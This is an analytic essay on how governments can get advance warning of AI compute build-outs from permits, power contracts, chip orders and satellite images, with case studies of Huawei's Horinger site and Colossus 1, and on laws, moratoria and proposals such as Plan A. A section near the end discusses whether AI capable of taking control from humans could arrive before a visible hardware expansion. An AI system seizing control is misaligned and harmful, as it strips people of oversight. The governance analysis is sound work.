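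A construction delay could provide a natural test of the model of proportional growth. Suppose a developer's R&D compute grew at half its usual logarithmic rate for a year or more while its use of research agents kept rising. If its capabilities grew at half their earlier rate, the model would be about right. If they kept growing as fast as before, labor would be replacing compute. Judging the result would require figures for the compute used on training, experiments and research agents, as well as tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. The test would also have to last long enough for models planned before the delay to stop affecting the results.

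## What permits, power contracts and chip orders reveal, and when

A company building a data center has to buy land, apply for permits, arrange power and order equipment long before the chips run, and other people learn something of its plans at each step. A government could treat this information as warning of a large increase in compute. Usable notice is warning early and detailed enough for a government to decide and act before the new capacity runs.

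### Six signals compared

The ratings for false signals in this table are rough judgments, because measured error rates exist for only a few of them.

| Signal | Who can see it | Notice before the chips run | How often it is false | User and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in chip factories | Anyone, from company results | Over 2 years | Rarely | Shows neither |
| Wafer and memory orders | Chip makers and their customers | 5–10 months from the start of production | Forecasts often, production rarely | Shows the chip's designer |
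| Land and air-quality permits | Local officials, often the public | 1–4 years | Often | Shows the site's developer, sometimes the user |
| Grid requests and power contracts | Utilities, sometimes the public | Up to 5 or 6 years | Requests very often, contracts less | Usually shows only the site's developer |
| Visible construction | Anyone with satellite images | 1–3.6 years before one gigawatt | Rarely false, often late | Cooling suggests AI, but the user may be unknown |
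| Chip deliveries | Sellers, buyers, sometimes customs | Weeks to 6 months | Rarely | Shows the owner, often not the user |

TSMC publishes its capital budget and the expected opening dates of new fabs, so anyone can learn of extra chip supply years ahead. This signal is fairly reliable because a half-built fab is expensive to abandon. But a fab can make phone chips as well as AI chips, and nobody can tell from its construction which developer will use its chips.

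Individual orders for wafers and memory are mostly private, but a leaked one can be unusually informative. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) names the user, the chip and the region for a data center still under construction. The report relies on unnamed sources, and plans can change.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that US data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the number of buildings and the owner. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak power. Many local governments put these documents online, though others publish nothing.

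Power plans overstate future construction more than any other signal. The main Texas grid operator was assessing requests for nearly five times its record demand. For on-site generation, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas power dedicated to data centers. That is about nine times the total capacity of the 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, and GE Vernova would need almost nine years to supply it at its 2026 production target. Companies will probably not build much of it soon.

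A signed contract is firmer than a request, and when a data center company sells shares, its prospectus may name the customer. But the contracted capacity may still arrive late or not at all. Bryant writes that SB Energy reported 8.8 gigawatts of contracted projects, much of it meant for OpenAI, but only a fraction was under construction and none was operating. Nscale disclosed a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, which may be able to cancel if Nscale delivers late.

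Chip deliveries are the most certain sign of new compute, but the buyers they identify are mostly cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Customs records add the destination country, but not who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses these records to estimate where chips end up.

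### A timeline for a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a large cloud company builds a site with one gigawatt of facility power. At Epoch AI's usual ratio, about 830 megawatts of that is IT power, enough for roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or about a million H100-equivalents. The site would add about 6 percent to the world's end-of-2025 stock of AI compute.

Epoch AI estimates that a fab processes the logic wafers about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The manufacturer must have the memory by the time packaging begins. Installation takes about another quarter, or 13 weeks. The notice from chip production alone is therefore

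16 + 13 = 29 weeks

or a little under seven months. Adding the lead times for power, factories and construction gives this timeline:

| Event | Time before the chips run |
|---|---|
| The cloud company starts planning its power supply | 5–6 years |
| TSMC decides to build a fab for the extra chips | 2.6–3.6 years |
| Work begins at the site | 1–3.6 years |
| Wafer processing | 29 weeks |
| Packaging, with memory already delivered | 21 weeks |
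| Chips ship | 13 weeks |

The fab's lead time is two to three years of construction plus the 29 weeks. It applies only if existing fabs cannot supply the chips. A new fab may need another year or two to reach full output.

Installation time is the least certain part of the last seven months. If it ranges from six weeks to six months, chip production gives five to ten months' notice, with faster installation leaving less. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks," according to Epoch AI.

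Only the manufacturers and their customers get the full seven months of warning. Nvidia reports quarterly sales a few weeks after the quarter ends, so a chip that ships on the first day of a quarter appears in the published figures almost four months later, when it is probably already running. For everyone else, construction is the earlier signal, because it starts at least a year before a site reaches one gigawatt.

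The year or more applies to the full gigawatt, but the first building can open much sooner. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 and be complete in September 2027. By that forecast, a government that planned around the completion date would be 18 months late for the first chips.

### How well outsiders track construction

In the satellite images that Epoch AI studies, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips can draw:

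IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips based on which chip models the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used a model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Elsewhere, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of figures from other evidence. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI fitted it to some of the same data. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

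Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. The model's estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts until Epoch AI learned that the apparent cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

The database began in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44 percent, at 86 sites. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, so between about a fifth and 70 percent could be missing. Some of the missing compute is in data centers below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find.

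Epoch AI's forecasts reach only two or three years ahead because it includes a planned site only after construction begins. Some rest on little evidence. For example, Epoch AI expects a fourth building at one site because the owner has cleared enough land for it. It dates the opening to January 2028 by assuming that foundation work began in May 2026 and that the building will take 20 months, like the third.

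The user can remain unknown even for a very large site. Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids to set a record for compute in November 2027 but named no user for it. It listed SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company statements at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the assessment is not fully independent. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center, and images confirmed this. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August. Khazna also postponed the first phase's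 expected completion from 2025 to December 2026.

The other site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, where xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Permits can understate what a company has built, and images taken regularly can reveal the difference.

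The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding sites or monitoring their use. Ordinary images show only the outside of a building, clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Thermal images might show how much heat a finished site gives off, but the Federation treats this as a subject for future research. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution.

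### The Huawei site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because outsiders have fewer documents to check images against. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) first worked out which buildings were likely to contain AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded it. They estimated that the four remaining buildings have 286 megawatts of IT power capacity.

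The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Water vapor was visible above a cooling tower at one, and colored ghost images around fans elsewhere indicated that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three buildings' power at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent in the area.

Cottier and Bye inferred the chips at Horinger from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, and between 5 and 6 percent after Colossus 2 grew later in November. Even the top of the interval would leave Horinger far behind Colossus 2.

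Work at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching the site would have had 20 months' notice. Three buildings were already operating when Epoch AI published its report in November 2026, but the report gave about 15 months' notice of another, which Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028. One date came from a Chinese government notice in September 2026 that a building had passed a completion filing.

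The evidence does not show who uses the compute. Huawei owns the chips, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many customers. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and running large models, so they do not show whether the campus is used for one or both.

### Colossus 1 changes hands

Compute can also move to another developer without any construction. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, "within the month" (Constellation Research, *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*).

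Epoch AI's record for the site shows 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of IT power both before and after the deal. Epoch AI learned of the new user from Anthropic's announcement and assumed that Anthropic started using the site on June 1. The site raised Anthropic's compute about 23 percent above its estimated level at the end of 2025, with less than four weeks' public notice. xAI had taken four months to build the much smaller first phase, even at a record pace.

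The site's purpose changed too. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, xAI's new owner, had trouble using the site for its own AI models. The problems included the site's mix of Nvidia chip generations and communication delays with two other campuses more than 10 miles away. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took the site for inference, which can run on mixed chips more easily than one large training job can.

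Financial filings revealed more, but later. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' documents. SpaceX's June prospectus gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2. By October, the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Anthropic disclosed the new terms on October 26, when it was preparing to sell shares. SpaceX's filings after June did not name Anthropic, and its quarterly reports mentioned only a "Customer B," which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic.

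From early 2027, either company can also cancel these contracts on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. A very large amount of compute could therefore change users within about three months, and the public might hear of it only afterward. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that such rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

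Similar deals could move much more compute. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five leading developers used about 10 million H100-equivalents, the amount ten one-gigawatt sites would hold. A developer could rent some of that compute without any permit, though long contracts tie up much of it.

### Why notice improves as slack runs out

A permit covers the building, its power equipment and its pollution, and the building can stay the same while its chips do different work. A developer that moves chips from serving customers to its largest training run files no new application, even if the run triples in size. A better algorithm also needs no permit, since developers can run it on the chips they already have.

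A company can rent chips in another country without importing any, so customs records show where the chips are but not which foreign customer is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

The growth identity shows how much of the increase construction signals can capture. They track only the installed stock, S, so the visible fraction of a training run's growth is

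V = g(S) / [g(f) + g(a) + g(S) + g(T)]

For a developer's total compute, only *a* and S matter. The five leading developers' compute grew about 4.2 times in 2025 while the stock tripled, so V was ln 3 / ln 4.2, or 77 percent. For Anthropic, whose compute grew 5.7 times, V was 63 percent. Training runs can be much less visible. If the stock grows 2.5 times in a year while a developer quadruples its compute and triples the fraction of that compute used in its largest run, the run grows twelvefold and V is only 37 percent.

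As the leading developers approach the limits on their share of the stock and on the size and length of their runs, V rises toward 100 percent. More compute then requires new chips and buildings, which outsiders can see a year or more ahead. Outsiders therefore get the least warning while slack remains. A single developer could still grow suddenly by taking compute from a rival, as Anthropic did, but the leading developers could not grow suddenly as a group.

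Algorithmic progress limits this improvement. If algorithms double in efficiency every six months, effective compute grows fourfold a year with no new hardware. Including that growth in the 2025 figures for the five developers lowers the visible fraction from 77 to 39 percent. If the developers' share of the stock then stopped rising while the stock kept tripling, the fraction would rise only to 44 percent. It would fall again if AI made algorithmic research much faster.

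## Whether governments can act in the time they get

Construction gives a government at least a year's notice of a large new site, and chip production gives manufacturers five to ten months' notice. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly a government can make and enforce a decision, and on whether it has the legal power to stop what it sees coming. Some researchers think regulating compute is the best way for governments to control AI. Others think governments will act too late, or that dangerous AI will need little new hardware.

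### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

The standard case for controlling compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper argues that compute has four properties useful to regulators. It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms make the chips. TSMC produces most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML.

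Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms low on detectability. They suggest that governments could use compute to see who can build advanced AI, to direct chips toward beneficial projects, and to enforce rules by withholding chips. They also warn that these powers could threaten privacy and concentrate too much power, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise.

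In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, and that recovering chips once they have spread widely may be practically impossible. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Epoch AI had found only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute by December 2026, but governments could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Missing 1.5 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave about 300,000 hidden, slightly more than Colossus 1 holds.

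### How long laws and rules take

Let N be the notice a signal gives, D the time a government needs to decide, and I the time until its decision takes effect. The notice is usable only if

N > D + I

Recent instruments differ enormously in speed:

| Instrument | Time to take effect | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months from proposal to enforcement | Enforceable since August 2026 |
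| US order on reporting large clusters | 90 days from signing | Revoked after 15 months |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 4 months from publication | Withdrawn just before companies had to comply |
| New York's pause on large data centers | At once | Planned to last up to a year |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 3 days from filing | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. A company could have planned, built and filled a gigawatt data center in that time. But that delay occurs only once, because the Commission can now investigate new models under existing powers. Its next decision could take months instead of years.

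The US rule on remote access was quick because it used existing export-control powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

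The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but for the next four years Chinese companies could still rent such chips abroad. The formula's D, the time spent deciding, was therefore about four years, and its I was three days.

Rules that an agency can issue quickly are also easy to reverse. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip controls to most of the world, but the next administration began to rescind it on May 13, two days before companies had to comply. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the resulting confusion over whether a 2023 license requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026. By then, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*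 (2026) had made it easier to sell chips as advanced as Nvidia's H200 to China. A data center takes years to build, so its developer may reasonably bet that today's rule will be gone before the center opens.

Export rules also don't stop a US developer from building in the United States, where most of the largest known sites are.

### Reporting duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, briefly required companies to report the location and total computing power of any large domestic cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center. That equals about 50,000 H100-equivalents at the 8-bit speed used to define them, so the order would have covered every gigawatt site.

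In September 2024, BIS proposed making this a quarterly requirement that would include clusters companies planned to acquire within six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Six months' notice of a cluster and its owner's name would have given a government much of the information it needs but can't get from observing construction.

No later US law fully replaces that duty. California and New York passed laws in 2025 for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but these require safety plans and incident reports, not advance notice of new clusters. The Chip Security Act, a bill from the same year, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The remote-access rule has a narrower reporting condition, which requires exporters to report sales they make under its exception for US-owned buyers.

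In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 training operations. A separate EU rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use every year. The two rules cover large models and the buildings that might run them, but neither shows which developer uses which building.

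Sastry and colleagues propose two measures that would help regulators track who is using advanced chips. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report very large users, and an international registry would record each transfer of an advanced chip. The reporting requirement would have revealed Anthropic's move into Colossus 1 to regulators, if the report had been due before the chips changed users. Sastry and colleagues warn that such records would also be valuable to spies, because they would show how far each developer had got.

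### Construction bans

State and local governments in the United States can stop a data center more directly than federal agencies can. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause construction of new large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Fifty megawatts can supply about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which happens to match the threshold in the 2023 federal order.

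New York acted quickly. By early June, its legislature had passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). By early December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Most other bans are local. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a count of 127 other US jurisdictions with moratoriums in August. By then, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes governors and state lawmakers as hesitant to follow New York. Lawmakers in 14 states had introduced restrictions. Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause before New York did, but the governor vetoed it.

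The main complaint about data centers is the price of electricity. Korolov cites university research projecting that data centers will raise average US electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by 2030, and by as much as 57 percent in some states. New York plans to use its pause to make data centers pay more for power or supply their own. A developer could meet that requirement without reducing its compute, so such a pause may end with the same data center running on its own gas turbines.

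Bans probably move more construction than they prevent. None of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program is in New York. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the sites, has banned future data centers. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, are fighting another of the sites, where foundation work had begun by April. Developers also move capacity for their own reasons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and moved the planned capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft then arranged to use a 900-megawatt site next door.

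The amount of disrupted construction is still substantial. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The projects represent about 4 gigawatts if those values include chips, at roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, or about 13 gigawatts if they cover only buildings, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. For comparison, the United States adds around 10 gigawatts a year. However, many of these projects might have failed anyway, and some will open later or elsewhere.

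A rough calculation shows how little a modest delay would slow AI. When the world's stock of compute grows 2.5 times in a year, the year's new chips make up 60 percent of the final stock. If bans delayed a tenth of those chips by a year, the stock would be 6 percent smaller, which amounts to

ln(1/0.94) / ln 2.5 = 0.07 years

or three to four weeks of growth. Delaying a third of them would cost about three months. The effect would be larger if Texas or the federal government imposed a ban, because developers would have fewer places to go and would have to start again on land, permits and power.

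### Proposals to slow the build-out itself

Sastry and colleagues describe two ways governments could control the pace of the build-out. One is a quota, under which regulators would limit how many AI chips factories could make each year. That would raise prices and discourage investment in new fabs, so governments could not quickly increase output if they changed their minds.

The alternative is a reserve, in which a government or group of governments buys most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices and releases them gradually. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order immediately and keeps the rest for at least six months. If the world's stock of chips would otherwise grow to 2.5 times its size each year, adding only half as many chips would reduce that to 1.75 times and cut the logarithmic growth rate by 39 percent. Buying half of the data center products Nvidia sells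 would cost about $54 billion a quarter, based on its latest revenue. The reserve could recover some of that by renting out the chips for safer uses, but they would lose value as newer ones appeared.

Neither measure would take away the chips developers already have. Sastry and colleagues also leave open whether anyone should have the power to set the pace of a whole field.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a more ambitious plan, "Plan A," a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a forecast. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing ones into data centers that each side could inspect, and set a limit on AI capabilities that they would raise together.

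Plan A would limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute allowances, according to the project's Daniel Kokotajlo in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If the world's compute doubled every year, its logarithmic growth rate would be only about a quarter below that of the recent 2.5-fold annual pace. The build-out would therefore continue, and most of the delay would come from the ceiling on capabilities.

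The inspection equipment would add an estimated 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, or $30 million to $300 million for a gigawatt site. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. If governments waited until 2027 to start preparing, they could have the equipment only just in time. The project's estimate is that Plan A, or something like it, has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

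*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with a draft treaty that would ban training above a compute threshold, monitor all large clusters, and restrict research that weakens the threshold. People could keep using existing models. By the paper's own account, the treaty would give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but a race to superintelligence would be worse.

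### The risk that a pause creates an overhang

If governments ban larger training runs but let companies keep building data centers, developers can use all the accumulated chips at once when the ban ends or fails. Kokotajlo warns that after a failed deal, developers might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 10-fold increase would take two and a half years and a 100-fold increase would take five.

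If the stock grows at a rate g(S) and algorithmic efficiency at a rate g(A), a pause of P years allows a jump in effective compute of

J = e^((g(S) + g(A)) × P)

The table shows the possible jump after two years. The last column assumes that algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every six months.

| Growth of the chip stock during the pause | Jump from chips alone | Jump including better algorithms |
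|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 16× |
| 2× a year | 4× | 64× |
| 2.5× a year | 6.3× | 100× |

A jump of this size would normally only return developers to the path they would have followed without a pause. They would end up ahead of that path only if the pause had led them to invest more, and they would more likely invest less because they would have no new models to sell. The danger is that a fast catch-up would give safety researchers far less time to study each stage than steady progress would have. But they would have had the pause to work on smaller models, and some of what they learned might carry over.

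Lifting the limit in stages would reduce the jump, but only while the agreement held. If it fails, Plan A proposes destroying the data centers built after the deal. This would remove most of the extra hardware, but the data centers cost around $30 billion per gigawatt, so each government would have a strong reason to break its promise to destroy its own. The threat would be more believable if each side could destroy or disable the other's new sites.

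Stopping construction as well would not prevent the jump from better algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Limits on compute might partly restrict it, because researchers need chips for experiments. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined innovations used in leading open models and found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The other half may matter more, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains in efficiency depended on scale.

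### Progress on chips that already run

Even a complete halt to construction would leave millions of chips in use. Developers could still move them to larger training runs or research, so governments would have to regulate how developers use compute. One of Kokotajlo's suggestions is to require developers to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development.

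OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025. Under such a limit, that half would shrink by a factor of 2.5, which is about a year's growth in compute at the recent pace. The loss would occur once, and R&D compute would then resume growing with the total. The limit would also require the kind of workload records that Dean and Larsen propose.

Most existing rules use training compute as a sign of danger. A fixed threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, training an equally capable one could fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest.

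*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally. The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the few companies that might reach a new capability first, because the leading developers' training runs have grown faster than the thresholds have become outdated. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the compute set by the EU's threshold. Thresholds are much less useful for stopping others from reaching the same capability later. Regulators could lower them every year, but the thresholds would then cover more and more companies. Barnett expects the approach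 to fail altogether if a single consumer GPU can ever train a dangerous model.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that thresholds have a further problem, because developers increasingly improve results by giving a model more computing time to answer. This inference scaling can raise a model's capabilities without more training, and it can be spread across many data centers, whereas a large training run works best at one site. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that regulators can't simply set a similar threshold for inference, since better algorithms will lower the compute that a dangerous use requires.

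Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on just a few. For this reason, both Barnett and Sastry and colleagues want governments to control training, before a dangerous model exists that people can copy. Barnett classes both creating and releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

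Ord's argument weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for treating construction as advance warning. A few copies of a model can run almost anywhere, but running millions takes buildings and power, just as training does. Hardware records can at least show who could run AI at that scale.

### AI that arrives before a visible expansion

Governments may also never see the expansion they are waiting for. Participants in an online debate around posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered whether AI capable of taking control from humans would come before or after a huge increase in hardware production. If the increase came first, it would be obvious that AI was transforming the economy. But even if AI progress slowed as developers used up existing hardware, they could still build AI capable of taking control before manufacturers had time to build many more factories.

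The answer depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. If it takes until 2040, there is plenty of time to build fabs. One participant thought expanding them tenfold would require AI to produce well over $1 trillion a year in economic value, and doubted this would happen long before AI became powerful enough to take over. Generative AI's revenue was nearly $200 billion a year in mid-2026, though it was growing fast.

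Governments would have some warning even of an early arrival, because the current build-out is visible and the companies most likely to build such a system are well known. But a government that waited for a tenfold increase in chip factories would probably act too late. To act in time, governments would need to directly measure AI's capabilities and its contribution to research.

### Time to prepare and power to stop

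Governments can use advance notice of a new data center even if they can't block it. In a year, an agency can hire technical staff, test the developer's current models, and help hospitals and power companies improve their defenses against cyberattacks. Most of that work is still useful if the forecast is wrong or the site opens late, so false signals, such as exaggerated requests for grid power, do limited harm when governments use them to prepare.

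Stopping a project requires much stronger evidence and a law that permits it. If an official blocks a $30 billion site because of a mistaken forecast, the owner loses a lot of money and will probably sue. The law has to exist before the warning comes. If governments needed a new law and it took as long as the EU AI Act, D + I would be more than five years, longer than the notice from almost any signal. Under existing powers, D + I could be a few weeks, short enough to act even on the five to ten months of notice from chip production.

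In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A overlooks this difference, writing that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." In the plan, an alarmed president quickly takes charge of AI laboratories and their data centers. But private companies own both, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts protect property, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

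The US government's record supports his objection. It introduced a requirement to report large clusters, which ended within 15 months, and the powers it can still use quickly apply mainly to exports. States and cities can stop construction, but they use that power to protect electricity bills and water, and only within their own borders. In late 2026 the European Commission had the clearest legal power over the most capable models, including to restrict their sale in Europe, but it could not stop a company from building a data center in Texas or training a model there.
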